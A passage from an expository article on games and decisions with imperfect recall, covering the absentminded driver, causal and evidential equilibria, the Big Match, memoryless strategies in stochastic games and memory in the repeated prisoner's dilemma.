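Even a driver who keeps to the plan values the trip at 1.6 on the road and only 4/3 in the bar, because counting by junctions gives double weight to trips that pass two of them, the ones that end at home or at the motel. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry describe a similar case. A passenger can buy a $30 lottery ticket at every stop, and each ticket pays $100 if the journey ends in a certain town, which happens one time in four. A single ticket bought at the start is worth only $25. But half of all journeys have a second stop, including all the winning ones, so a passenger who buys at every stop holds two tickets whenever they win, and gains $5 a journey on average. The passenger's opinion of the tickets changes on the road because buying at every stop is a different gamble from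 buying once.

### One player as several selves

Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver is in effect a series of separate decision makers, each of whom controls one move and predicts the others. Economists have used such "selves" since the 1950s to study people whose preferences change over time. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018), Lambert, Marple and Shoham extend the idea to games with many players and note that it suits organisations whose members can't coordinate.

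The office with a new caretaker every morning is such an organisation. A caretaker who doubts the card's instructions can ignore them today, but tomorrow's caretaker will still follow them. The manager can change what every caretaker does by rewriting the card. It is harder to say whether a single forgetful person is more like the caretaker or the manager. Lambert and colleagues accept that their approach is less relevant when a player has more control over later moves.

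### Causal and evidential equilibria

The same two kinds of change distinguish two rival theories of choice in philosophy. Under *causal decision theory*, people should consider only what their choice causes. Under *evidential decision theory*, they should consider everything their choice is evidence for, including what they do in identical situations. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) defines a notion of equilibrium based on each theory.

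In a *causal equilibrium*, the player can't gain at any information set it reaches by changing only its current move, assuming it follows the plan at all other nodes, even those in the same information set. In an *evidential equilibrium*, the player can't gain by changing its rule at an information set, assuming it uses the new rule on every visit there, past and future, and follows the plan at all other information sets.

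Each notion needs its own way of forming beliefs. A causal player uses *visit frequencies*, as the driver did to arrive at 0.6. If P(h) is the probability of reaching node h, the player at information set X believes it is at h with probability

P(h) / Σ P(h′)

where the sum runs over all the nodes h′ in X. An evidential player uses *per-play* beliefs. It asks how likely each complete play is, given that the play passes through X at least once, and doesn't give extra weight to plays that pass through X several times.

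A bet based on an example from Piccione and Rubinstein shows why the pairing matters. Chance tosses a fair coin. After heads the player reaches an information set once, and after tails it reaches the set twice. On each visit it can accept a bet that wins g dollars if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A player who always accepts wins g half the time and loses $2 half the time, so accepting is a good plan only if g is more than 2. During play, the player accepts under these conditions:

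| Beliefs | Probability of heads | Considers only the present bet | Assumes the same choice on every visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit frequencies | 1/3 | g > 2 | g > 4 |
| Per play | 1/2 | g > 1 | g > 2 |

The causal and evidential players are in the top middle and bottom right of the table, and both accept the bet exactly when they should. The other two combinations count the second visit either twice or not at all. With per-play beliefs and one bet at a time, for instance, the player accepts a bet that pays $1.10 for a win, and loses 45 cents a game on average. Philosophers call this set-up the Sleeping Beauty problem, and disagree about whether the probability of heads is 1/3 or 1/2. Either answer leads to good choices when combined with the right theory of choice.

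The absentminded driver should keep to p = 2/3 on both the causal and evidential accounts. We have already checked the causal case. In the evidential case, every trip passes through the information set, so reaching a junction doesn't rule out any possible trip. The driver's expected payoff on the road is therefore still U(p), as it was in the bar.

### Every optimal plan passes, but so do some bad ones

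In any one-player game, every optimal plan is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal equilibrium. The first claim holds because the chance of reaching an information set doesn't depend on the rule the player uses there. If a new rule looks better to an evidential player on arrival, it would also have looked better at the start, so the original plan wasn't optimal.

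The second step uses a fact about slopes. Let Fr(X) be the expected number of visits to information set X. Tewolde and colleagues show that if the player makes move a slightly more likely at X, the payoff from the start changes at the rate

Fr(X) × (causal value of a at X)

We can write the driver's payoff as c² + 4ce, where c and e are the probabilities of continuing and exiting. The payoff's rate of change is 2c + 4e with respect to c and 4c with respect to e. At c = 2/3 and e = 1/3, both rates equal 8/3. The driver expects to visit 5/3 junctions, and dividing 8/3 by 5/3 gives 1.6, the causal value we found for both moves.

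If a causal player could gain by switching from one move to another, the second move would have the higher slope. Shifting a little probability from the first move to the second on every visit would then raise the payoff, so the plan could not be an evidential equilibrium. Every finite one-player game has an optimal plan, so it also has an equilibrium of each kind.

Neither implication works in reverse. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, the player has moves L, C and R at one information set, which it may visit twice, and moves X and Y at another. Playing L, then R, then X earns 5. Playing R at once and then Y earns 1. Everything else earns 0. Compare three plans:

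| Plan | Payoff | Causal equilibrium? | Evidential equilibrium? | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, with X at the other set | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| R, with Y at the other set | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| L or R, half each, with X at the other set | 1.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A player using the first plan needs two departures from C to earn anything, so no single departure helps. An evidential player would notice that switching to a mixture of L and R on every visit earns 1.25. To do better, a player using the second plan would have to change its behaviour at both information sets at once, which neither test covers.

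If the player is never absentminded, changing the action on one visit is the same as changing it on every visit, so the two notions coincide. But an equilibrium can still be bad. Suppose a player chooses L or R twice, forgets the first choice, and earns 1 for LL, 2 for RR and nothing otherwise. Always choosing L is an equilibrium, because changing either choice alone earns nothing. An algorithm that searches for equilibria can therefore stop at a poor plan.

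### Recomputing the plan

In a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why the driver shouldn't follow the plan that was best at the start, either by remembering it or by working it out again at each junction. This works for the driver, who has only one best plan. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) shows that it can fail when two plans tie for best.

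Piccione and Rubinstein give an example of a game without absentmindedness. Chance picks left or right with equal probability. The player sees the result and can either stop and earn 2 or continue. A player who continues forgets the result and then has to guess it. If chance picked left, a correct guess earns 3 and a wrong one loses 6. If it picked right, a correct guess earns 4 and a wrong one loses 2. The best plan is to stop on the left, continue on the right and guess "right", which earns 3 on average.

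When chance picks left, this player may regret the plan, since continuing and guessing "left" would earn 3 instead of 2. But a player who changed the later guess only when chance picked left would be using the plan itself to remember the pick. Piccione and Rubinstein think this is sometimes realistic. For example, an officer at the front may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to send an order to fire. Halpern and Pass allow only changes that respect the information sets. A player who can't carry any information forward should stop on the left, because continuing would lead to the guess "right" and a loss of 6.

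If the payoffs on the right are also 3 and −6, two plans are equally good. The player can continue only on the left and guess "left", or continue only on the right and guess "right", and either plan earns 2.5 on average. A player who remembers the rules but not which plan it chose can't find the right guess by recomputing the best plan, because both plans are equally good. Guessing at random would lose 1.5 on average, so Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent player might stop on either side and accept 2.

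### When observations disagree

In an MDP, one strategy gives the highest value in every state at once. Singh and colleagues show a related problem in POMDPs, where there may be no memoryless strategy that does the same for every observation. Here the value of an observation is the expected discounted payoff from then on, averaged over the states that could produce the observation and weighted by their long-run frequencies under the strategy.

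We can read their example as a loan. In the first round, the player either borrows 100 or lends 100. In the second, it repays the money or gets it back. Nothing happens in the third round, and then the cycle starts again. The player can see which round it is in, but in the second round it can't see whether it is a borrower or a lender. With γ = 0.9 and no scaling, the values are as follows:

| Observation | Always borrow | Always lend |
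|---|---|---|
| First round | 36.9 | −36.9 |
| Second round | −70.1 | 70.1 |
| Third round | 33.2 | −33.2 |

Borrowing is best when judged from the first and third rounds, but lending is best when judged from the second. Choosing at random only moves all three values towards zero.

Borrowing in future is better from both states, since γ makes money now worth more than money later. Under the rule "always borrow", being a borrower in the second round is worth −70.1 and being a lender would be worth 129.9. Under "always lend", these values fall to −129.9 and 70.1. But a player who always borrows is always a borrower in the second round. Changing the strategy changes both the value of each state and the chance that the player is in that state, given the observation.

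The absentminded driver's decision also affects where the driver is likely to be, since exiting more often makes it more likely that the junction the driver has reached is the first. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that standard expected utility theory instead assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on the player's act.

### Choosing a standpoint

The probabilities of the starting states don't depend on the strategy, so we can compare all strategies on the same terms by their expected payoff from the start. With discounting, there is always a best memoryless strategy. *Geometry of Policy Improvement* (2017) explains that the payoff from a given starting distribution reaches a maximum because it changes continuously with the player's action probabilities, which form a closed and bounded set.

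Piccione and Rubinstein consider it obviously right to commit to the plan that is best at the start, although they remain undecided about how to resolve the paradox. For a driver with one trip to make, it is natural to judge plans from the start. Singh and colleagues object that when play never ends, this gives too much weight to the first observation. They suggest weighting each observation by how often the player sees it in the long run.

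This removes the discount factor from the comparison. Let P(s) be the long-run share of time in state s, and r̄ the long-run average reward. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. If we average this over P, the next state has the same distribution as the present one, so

Σ P(s)V(s) = r̄ + γ Σ P(s)V(s)

and the weighted value is r̄/(1 − γ). The strategy with the highest weighted value is therefore the one with the highest long-run average, whatever the discount factor. In the loan example, the three observations are equally frequent and their values add up to zero under every strategy, which is correct, since each loan is eventually repaid in full.

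The best strategy as judged from the first round can differ from the best strategy in the long run. Suppose each loan carries 5% interest. From the first round, borrowing 100 and repaying 105 is attractive to a player with discount factor γ = 0.9, because the repayment counts for only 94.5. In the long run, always borrowing loses 5 per cycle, while always lending gains 5.

Naik and colleagues, in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), argue for using the long-run average reward whenever a learning program can't represent every strategy. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), a study of pricing software, uses it for this reason. Naik and colleagues' title overstates the case, since fixing a distribution over starting states also gives a complete ranking of strategies. But their objection to discounting does apply to anyone who hopes to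 maximise the discounted value from every state at once.

The long-run average has its own weakness, which is that a best memoryless strategy may not exist. Suppose a caretaker cannot see which way a plant is facing and has one button that turns it from the window to the room or back. The caretaker earns a point each evening that the plant faces the window and is left there. The plant starts facing the room. If the caretaker presses the button with a small probability p each evening, the average is (1 − p)/2, so lowering p raises the average as long as p stays above zero. At p = 0 the plant never turns and the average drops to zero, so no memoryless strategy is best. Montúfar and colleagues assume a single long-run distribution, which rules out such cases.

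## Can a memoryless player hold out against an opponent?

In most of the problems so far, the player has faced only chance, but an opponent can choose moves that exploit the player's strategy. In games on graphs, where the players take turns, a memoryless strategy was often good enough even against an opponent who remembered everything. In this section, both players see the state but move at the same time. A memoryless player can do as well as one with memory if it knows how heavily to discount the future, but without knowing this it may be unable to guarantee itself anything.

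### Shapley's theorem

In each round of a *stochastic game*, two players, Max and Min, see the state s and simultaneously choose moves a and b. Max receives r(s, a, b) from Min, and the next state is s′ with probability α(s′ | s, a, b). Shapley (1953) introduced this model in *Stochastic Games*. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game.

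Shapley proved that if payoffs are discounted, both players have optimal memoryless strategies. Each state s has a value V(s). Starting from s, Max's strategy guarantees an expected payoff of at least V(s), and Min's strategy holds it to at most V(s), even against an opponent who remembers everything and knows the strategy.

The proof resembles the one for MDPs, except that the value of a one-round game replaces the maximum:

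V(s) = val [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ α(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) ]

Here "val" means the highest expected payoff that Max can guarantee by choosing a at random. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is also the lowest expected payoff that Min can hold Max to by choosing b at random. As before, the equation has exactly one solution.

Suppose that in each state s, Max chooses each action a with the probability that secures V(s) in the one-round game. Then, whatever Min does and remembers, the score from the MDP proof (the discounted payoff so far plus γⁿ V(s) for the current state s) never falls on average, so Max secures at least V of the first state. The same argument works for Min with the roles swapped.

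Unlike the best table in an MDP, these strategies may need to be random, because an opponent can exploit a predictable move. If the game has a known last round instead of a discount factor, applying the same reasoning backwards from that round gives both players optimal clock strategies. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) proves both results.

### The best reply to a memoryless opponent

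Suppose Min uses a memoryless strategy that makes move b in state s with probability y(b | s). If Max makes move a there, the expected payoff and the chance of reaching s′ are

Σ y(b | s) r(s, a, b) and Σ y(b | s) α(s′ | s, a, b)

where both sums run over b. These depend only on the present state and Max's move, so Max faces an MDP in which Min's choices are just another source of chance. Max therefore has a best reply that is both memoryless and deterministic, for discounted payoffs and for long-run averages.

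This requires Max to see the state. If Max sees only an observation and Min is memoryless, Max faces a POMDP, where memory can help. If Min uses a clock, Max may need one too.

The result also makes memoryless strategies easy to test. To find out what such a strategy guarantees, we need to check only the opponent's deterministic memoryless replies, and there are finitely many of them.

### The Big Match

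Gillette introduced a game in 1957 that became known as the *Big Match*. In each round, a hider secretly picks 0 or 1 and a guesser tries to guess it. A correct guess earns the guesser a point. But if the guesser ever guesses 1, play stops, and the result of that round repeats forever:

| | Hider picks 0 | Hider picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesser guesses 0 | 1 point, play continues | 0 points, play continues |
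| Guesser guesses 1 | 0 points in this and every later round | 1 point in this and every later round |

The guesser wants to stop when the hider has picked 1, but has only one chance to do so.

The hider can hold the guesser to an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin every round, which requires no memory. *The Big Match under Translation-Invariant Charges* (Neyman, 2026) gives a short proof that no strategy of the hider does better. Let qₜ be the probability that the hider picks 1 in round t if play has not stopped. If qₜ is never above 1/2, a guesser who always guesses 0 expects at least half a point in every round. Otherwise, the guesser can guess 0 until the first round in which qₜ exceeds 1/2 and stop play in that round, which also gives at least half a point on average in every round.

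This reply depends on knowing the hider's strategy. A guesser who doesn't know it can still secure 1/2 if the discount factor is known. Scale the payoffs so that a point every round is worth 1, and suppose the guesser stops with probability p in each round. With V = 1/2, the two sides of Shapley's equation match if

(1 − p)(1 − γ + γ/2) = p + (1 − p)γ/2

The left side is the guesser's expected payoff if the hider picks 0 in the current round, and the right side is the payoff if the hider picks 1. The solution is p = (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which makes both sides equal 1/2. For γ = 0.9, the guesser should stop with probability 1/11 in each round. If the game instead has a known length, the guesser should stop with probability 1/(n + 1) when n rounds remain, including the current one.

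The right stopping chance therefore depends on how far ahead the guesser needs to look. We can see what happens if the guesser uses the wrong discount factor by checking two replies, always picking 0 and always picking 1. The table shows the payoff from whichever is worse for the guesser:

| Chance of stopping in each round | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
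| 1/101 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1/1,001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

A guesser who stops too readily does badly against a hider who always picks 0, because play soon ends on a wrong guess. Stopping too rarely works badly against a hider who always picks 1, because the guesser earns nothing in the early rounds, which carry most of the weight.

### Nothing is secure in the long run

Now suppose the guesser has to do well in every sufficiently long game, without knowing its length. No memoryless strategy secures a positive long-run average:

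- If the guesser never stops, the hider always picks 1 and the guesser never earns a point.
- If the guesser stops with the same positive probability in every round, the hider always picks 0. Sooner or later the guesser stops on a wrong guess, and earns nothing from then on.

A clock doesn't help either. Let pₜ be the probability that the guesser stops in round t if play has got that far. The draws in different rounds are independent, so if the hider always picks 0, the probability of never stopping is

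Π (1 − pₜ) ≤ exp(−Σ pₜ)

If the pₜ add up to infinity, this probability is zero. The guesser is then certain to stop on a wrong guess, and the long-run average is zero.

If the pₜ have a finite sum, for any small number ε there is a round T after which they add up to less than ε. The hider picks 0 up to round T and 1 after that. If the guesser stops by round T, the guess is wrong. After round T, the guesser stops with probability less than ε, and otherwise earns nothing more. The points earned before round T don't affect the long-run average, which is therefore less than ε.

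The guesser has difficulty because the same strategy must do well over every long horizon. The right stopping chance for any one horizon falls towards zero as the horizon grows. A stopping chance of exactly zero doesn't work, because the hider can then pick 1 forever without risk.

### Watching the hider

Blackwell and Ferguson solved the problem in 1968 with a strategy that depends on the hider's past moves. The guesser keeps a tally k, which starts at some whole number M. It goes up by 1 when the hider picks 0 and down by 1 when the hider picks 1. In each round, the guesser stops with probability

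1/(k + 1)²

For M = 9, the guesser's chance of stopping starts at 1/100. It falls to 1/400 if the hider has picked 0 ten more times than 1, and rises to 1/25 if the hider has picked 1 five more times than 0. If the hider has picked 1 nine more times than 0, the guesser is certain to stop.

After many 0s, the guesser has earned many points and has little reason to stop. After many 1s, the guesser has few points, but the hider has been taking risks, so the guesser becomes more likely to stop. The trick that worked against clock strategies therefore fails, because if the hider waits for the chance of stopping to become small and then switches to picking 1, the chance goes back up.

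Renault's proof first gives the guesser an imaginary credit for each round: 1/2 while play continues, and 1 or 0 once the guesser has stopped on a right or wrong guess. The claim is that when the tally is k, the expected credit in every later round is at least

g(k) = k/(2(k + 1))

This holds if play is still going at the end, since 1/2 is more than g(k). We can then add rounds one at a time at the beginning. If k is at least 1, the two cases are:

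- If the hider picks 0, stopping is worth nothing and the tally otherwise rises, so the guesser has at least (1 − 1/(k + 1)²) g(k + 1) = g(k).
- If the hider picks 1, stopping is worth 1 and the tally otherwise falls, so the guesser has at least 1/(k + 1)² + (1 − 1/(k + 1)²) g(k − 1) = g(k).

The square in the stopping rule makes both equations hold. If k is 0, the guesser stops at once and has at least g(0) = 0.

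It remains to compare the credit with real points. While play continues, the guesser has earned one point for each 0. The tally hasn't dropped below zero, so the hider has picked 1 at most M times more often than 0. After t rounds, the guesser therefore has at least (t − M)/2 points, which is at most M/2 less than the credit. Over T rounds, the expected average is at least

M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T)

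whatever the hider does. With M = 9, this is 0.405 over 100 rounds and approaches 0.45 as T grows. With M = 99, it is zero over 100 rounds but about 0.49 over 10,000. A larger M therefore brings the long-run guarantee closer to 1/2, but takes longer to pay off. Together with the hider's fair coin, this shows that the long-run value of the game is 1/2.

The tally has no upper limit, and a later section explains how much memory the guesser really needs.

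### Beyond the Big Match

In 1981, Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that every stochastic game with finitely many states and moves has a long-run value. Their strategy builds on Shapley's memoryless ones. In each round, the player makes the move that would be optimal for some discount factor, then adjusts that factor according to the payoffs. Renault explains that the player becomes more patient after high payoffs and concentrates on the near future after low ones.

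Many games don't require memory. Neyman lists three kinds in which both players have memoryless strategies that are optimal in the long run: games where the players take turns, games where play keeps returning to every state whatever the players do, and games where only one player's moves affect the state. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg's *On Stochastic Games with Stationary Optimal Strategies* (1978) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such strategies to exist.

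The advantage of memory in the Big Match also depends on how we average the payoffs. The usual long-run average starts in the first round and covers longer and longer stretches of play. Neyman studies other ways to average an endless stream of payoffs, requiring only that the average stay the same if we drop the first round. Some of these averages count only long blocks of rounds, so far apart that they make up a vanishing share of the game.

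Against any strategy of the guesser, even one with perfect memory, the hider can choose a sequence with so few 1s that stopping is almost always a mistake. If the 1s are placed at random, an endless sequence still contains runs of 1s of every length. An average taken only over these runs gives the guesser nothing unless the guesser has already stopped on a correct guess, which is unlikely. Neyman then uses a harder argument to construct a single average, fixed before either player chooses a strategy, under which no guesser can secure anything, so a memoryless guesser does no worse than any other.

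### When the opponent is memoryless too

Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025), in *Playing against a stationary opponent*, ask how simple a player's strategy can be when the opponent must be memoryless. Their question comes from *robust* MDPs, in which a decision maker doesn't know the exact probabilities of the next state and prepares for the worst case. Nature chooses those probabilities once, so it behaves like a memoryless opponent.

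If the hider in the Big Match picks 1 with the same probability y in every round, the guesser needs only one coin toss, stopping in the first round on heads and never stopping on tails. Stopping is worth y and never stopping is worth 1 − y, so the expected payoff is 1/2 for every y and every discount factor. This is a clock strategy, and it fails against a hider with a clock, who can pick 0 in the first round and 1 in all the others.

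Grand-Clément and Vieille then modify the game by letting the hider pass. A pass earns the guesser half a point and cancels any attempt to stop, so play continues. The value is still 1/2, but the single coin toss no longer secures it. If the hider passes half the time and otherwise picks 1, the guesser who attempts to stop has only a 50% chance of succeeding. The expected payoff is

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375

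because the attempt happens and succeeds one time in four, and otherwise the guesser earns half a point in every second round.

A strategy with two memory states does secure 1/2 in the long run. The guesser tosses a fair coin each round and attempts to stop as long as it lands heads. After the first tails, the guesser gives up for good. The guesser has to remember only whether they have given up.

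To see why this works, suppose the hider passes with probability q. The guesser makes exactly n attempts with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and the hider cancels them all with probability qⁿ. The probability that play never stops is therefore

Σ qⁿ/2ⁿ⁺¹ = 1/(2 − q)

If the hider never picks 1, the guesser earns points only if play never stops. The guesser then averages 1 − q/2 points per round, so the expected payoff is (1 − q/2)/(2 − q) = 1/2. If the hider never picks 0, the guesser earns 1 if play stops and q/2 otherwise, so the expected payoff is again 1/2. A hider who mixes 0s and 1s does no better.

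No clock strategy comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 against every memoryless hider. Grand-Clément and Vieille prove this by considering the expected number of attempts, which is the sum of the probabilities of an attempt in each round. A version of their argument uses 0.72 as the dividing line:

- If the expected number is at least 0.72, the hider always picks 0. The guesser earns points in the long run only by making no attempt at all. Since the draws are independent, the probability of this is at most exp(−0.72), or about 0.487.
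- If the expected number is below 0.72, the hider picks 1 in one round out of five and otherwise passes. Play stops with probability at most 0.72/5 = 0.144. If it doesn't stop, the guesser averages 0.4 points per round, so the expected payoff is at most 0.144 + 0.856 × 0.4, or about 0.486.

The strategy with two memory states avoids this because its attempts are not independent. It makes one attempt on average, but half the time it makes none.

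Grand-Clément and Vieille prove that similar strategies with two memory states come as close as we like to the value in any game where the players' choices matter in only one state and play can leave that state only if each player makes a move from their own list of risky moves. The player doesn't need to watch the opponent in any of these games. In another game, whose value is 1/2, however, any strategy that ignores the opponent's moves secures at most 1/3. So a player may need to learn from the opponent's moves even when they know the opponent is memoryless.

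### Games with no equilibrium

In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Optimal strategies in a two-player game like Shapley's form a Nash equilibrium. Discounted games with more players and differing interests also have a memoryless equilibrium if everyone sees the state. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits this extension to Fink.

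When players forget, a finite game can lack an equilibrium in behaviour strategies. *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) gives an example. Lambert and colleagues illustrate the problem by adding a policeman to the absentminded driver's trip.

The driver is now fleeing a policeman. She can take the first exit, take the second or stay on the motorway, but she can't tell the exits apart. The policeman waits either at the first exit or further along the motorway, and a camera ensures he catches her if she takes the second exit. The driver wins 1 from the policeman if she escapes and 0 if he catches her. She therefore escapes if she takes the first exit while he waits on the motorway, or if she passes both exits while he waits at the first.

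If she continues with probability p at each exit and he waits at the first exit with probability q, her chance of escaping is

p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

For any fixed q above zero, the graph of this expression against p curves upwards, so its highest point is at p = 0 or p = 1. If q is zero, the best choice is p = 0. The driver should therefore never randomise. But if she always exits, the policeman waits at the first exit, and she would do better to continue. If she always continues, he waits on the motorway, and she would do better to exit. So whatever pair of strategies they choose, at least one of them would do better to change.

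The usual proof that an equilibrium exists applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to each player's best replies to the others' strategies. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies that are all best replies to one another. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that each set of best replies be *convex*, which means that if two strategies are best replies, every strategy between them is too.

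The driver's best replies fail this condition. Suppose the policeman chooses each place half the time:

| Driver's chance of continuing | Chance of escaping |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

When q = 1/2, always exiting and always continuing are both best replies for the driver, but a strategy halfway between them is not, because it sometimes leads her to the camera at the second exit. As q rises past 1/2, her best reply jumps from p = 0 to p = 1. The policeman would be willing to randomise only if p² = 1 − p, which means p ≈ 0.62, and the driver never wants to choose that value.

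The proof works again with mixed strategies. If the driver tosses a single coin before setting out and then either exits at the first opportunity or never exits, her payoff is a weighted average of the two plans' payoffs, so any mixture of best replies is also a best reply. In equilibrium, both players toss fair coins and she escapes half the time. If she had perfect recall, her mixed strategy would have an equivalent behaviour strategy by Kuhn's theorem, but an absentminded driver can't remember the result of the toss at the second exit.

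Without that coin, the order in which the players commit to their strategies matters. If the driver commits first, she can secure an escape probability of only 0.38, by choosing p ≈ 0.62. If the policeman commits first, he can't keep her escape probability below 0.5. The game therefore has no value in behaviour strategies.

An equilibrium can also fail to exist when no player is absentminded. Tewolde and colleagues give an example like the earlier matching game, in which a penalty taker chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice. The kick succeeds only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. Neither player can favour one side in equilibrium, because the other player would exploit it. But if both choose each side half the time, the penalty taker earns 0 on average but could earn 1 by always choosing left.

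Lambert and colleagues get around the lack of an equilibrium by requiring only a causal equilibrium, which every finite game has. In such an equilibrium of the driver's game, the driver continues with probability 0.62 and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability 0.45. She escapes 38% of the time, although always taking the first exit would raise this to 55%.

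## Does forgetting help or harm cooperation?

In the Big Match and the driver's escape from the policeman, one player's gain was the other's loss. When two players can both gain by cooperating, each also has to think about how the other will react, which depends on what the other remembers. Players who forget everything can't reward or punish each other, which makes some kinds of cooperation impossible. But in some games, one player trusts another only because the other forgets.

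### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In each round of the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

If the players can't see past rounds, a memoryless strategy is a single number, the probability of cooperating in each round. Against an opponent who cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns an average of 3q and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting earns 1 + q more and doesn't reduce later payoffs, because the opponent can't react to it. Constant defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and both players earn 1 per round when they could have earned 3 by cooperating.

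One such player is enough to rule out cooperation. If X can't see what Y does, Y has no reason to cooperate, so X has no reason to either, however good Y's memory is.

If both players see the result of the last round, a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result, plus a rule for the first round. It is still memoryless, with that result as the observation, but specialists call it a *memory-one* strategy.

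One such strategy is to cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and to defect otherwise. If both players use it, they cooperate forever and earn 3 per round. A player who defects once earns 5 in that round, but from then on the opponent always defects, so the best the player can earn is 1 per round. With the usual scaling by 1 − γ, defecting doesn't pay if

3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ = 5 − 4γ

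that is, if γ is at least 1/2. Once cooperation has broken down, neither player can restore it alone, so both do best to keep defecting, as the strategy prescribes. The strategy is therefore an equilibrium whenever γ ≥ 1/2. With γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting only 1.4.

We can also read γ as the probability of another round. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is known, but that cooperation becomes possible when the players can't foresee the end. The players need to remember the previous round, but it helps if they don't know how many rounds are left.

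Under this strategy, a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good. *Tit for tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, lets the opponent restore cooperation by cooperating again. But it requires more patience. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against it earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 + γ), so tit for tat is an equilibrium only if γ is at least 2/3. Two players using tit for tat also keep punishing each other in turn after one mistake. A more generous version forgives about one defection in ten, which eventually restores cooperation.

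*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) studies strategies that depend on the opponent's last n moves, and shows that cooperative "partner" strategies exist for every repeated prisoner's dilemma and every memory length. Its analysis relies on the fact that a player can reply optimally to such a strategy by considering only their own last n moves, because the opponent reacts to nothing else.

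### Does a longer memory give an advantage?

Remembering more rounds gives a player no advantage against an opponent who remembers only the last one, as Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. If X uses a memory-one strategy, then for every strategy Y could use, however long its memory, some memory-one strategy for Y gives both players the same average scores.

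A player facing a memoryless opponent is in an MDP, so Y has a best reply that needs only the last round. Press and Dyson's result covers all of Y's strategies, including bad ones. The proof uses the same kind of averaging as Derman and Strauch's. It replaces Y's strategy with one that cooperates after each of the four possible results of a round as often as the original did in the long run, and ignores everything earlier. Because X reacts only to the last round, each result is still followed by each other result as often as before, so the average scores don't change.

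For example, suppose X plays tit for tat and Y defects in every fourth round, which requires Y to count. In each cycle, Y defects alone once, X defects alone once (to punish Y), and both cooperate twice. Y therefore defects after half of the rounds in which both cooperated, and never after any other result. If Y instead tosses a coin to decide whether to defect after each round of mutual cooperation, and cooperates after any other result, each result is as frequent as before. Both players average 2.75 either way.

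The result assumes that the game repeats indefinitely with the same moves and payoffs, that X's strategy stays fixed, and that the players choose independently given their shared history. It applies to long-run averages, and the copy may fail if those averages depend on how play starts. Press and Dyson contrast the repeated dilemma with bridge, where a player who remembers all the cards has an advantage over one who remembers only the last trick.

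### Extortion

Because longer memories make no difference, Press and Dyson could look for powerful memory-one strategies without worrying about cleverer opponents. They found that X can force a fixed relationship between the two players' scores. With the following strategy, X's average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as Y's does, whatever Y does:

| Last round | X's chance of cooperating next | That chance minus X's last move | (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1) |
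|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only X cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 | 7/26 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts X's last move as 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she defected, so it gives the expected change in her cooperation from one round to the next. Over many rounds, these changes add up to at most 1 in either direction, so their long-run average is zero. The last column is 26 times the third, so its average must be zero too. If s(X) and s(Y) are the average scores, this means that

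s(X) − 1 = 3 [s(Y) − 1]

Press and Dyson prove this with a determinant that equals zero and call such strategies *zero-determinant* strategies. Y can still choose how much both players earn. Y does best by always cooperating, which earns X about 3.73 and Y about 1.91. Other strategies of this kind let X fix Y's score at any level between 1 and 3, but X can't fix her own score.

If Y simply adjusts its strategy to raise its own score, it should end up cooperating fully and leave X with most of the gains. Press and Dyson's numerical experiments all ended this way. But if Y realises that X might change strategy, Y can refuse to cooperate until X offers better terms.

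### Winning matches and scoring points

Some commentators took this to mean that selfishness had beaten tit for tat. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, calls the discovery astounding but rejects this conclusion. Extortion works against a single opponent who gives in. Tit for tat never outscores its opponent in a match, but it does well in a large population because cooperating with many others gives it a high total score.

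Tit for tat and the extortionist do badly against each other. Tit for tat makes both players' average scores equal, while the extortionist keeps its own average three times as far above 1 as its opponent's. Both conditions can hold only if each player averages 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Two extortionists also average 1, for the same reason. Shulman reports that in a tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, an extortionate strategy won more matches than any other strategy except constant defection, but came second to last in total points.

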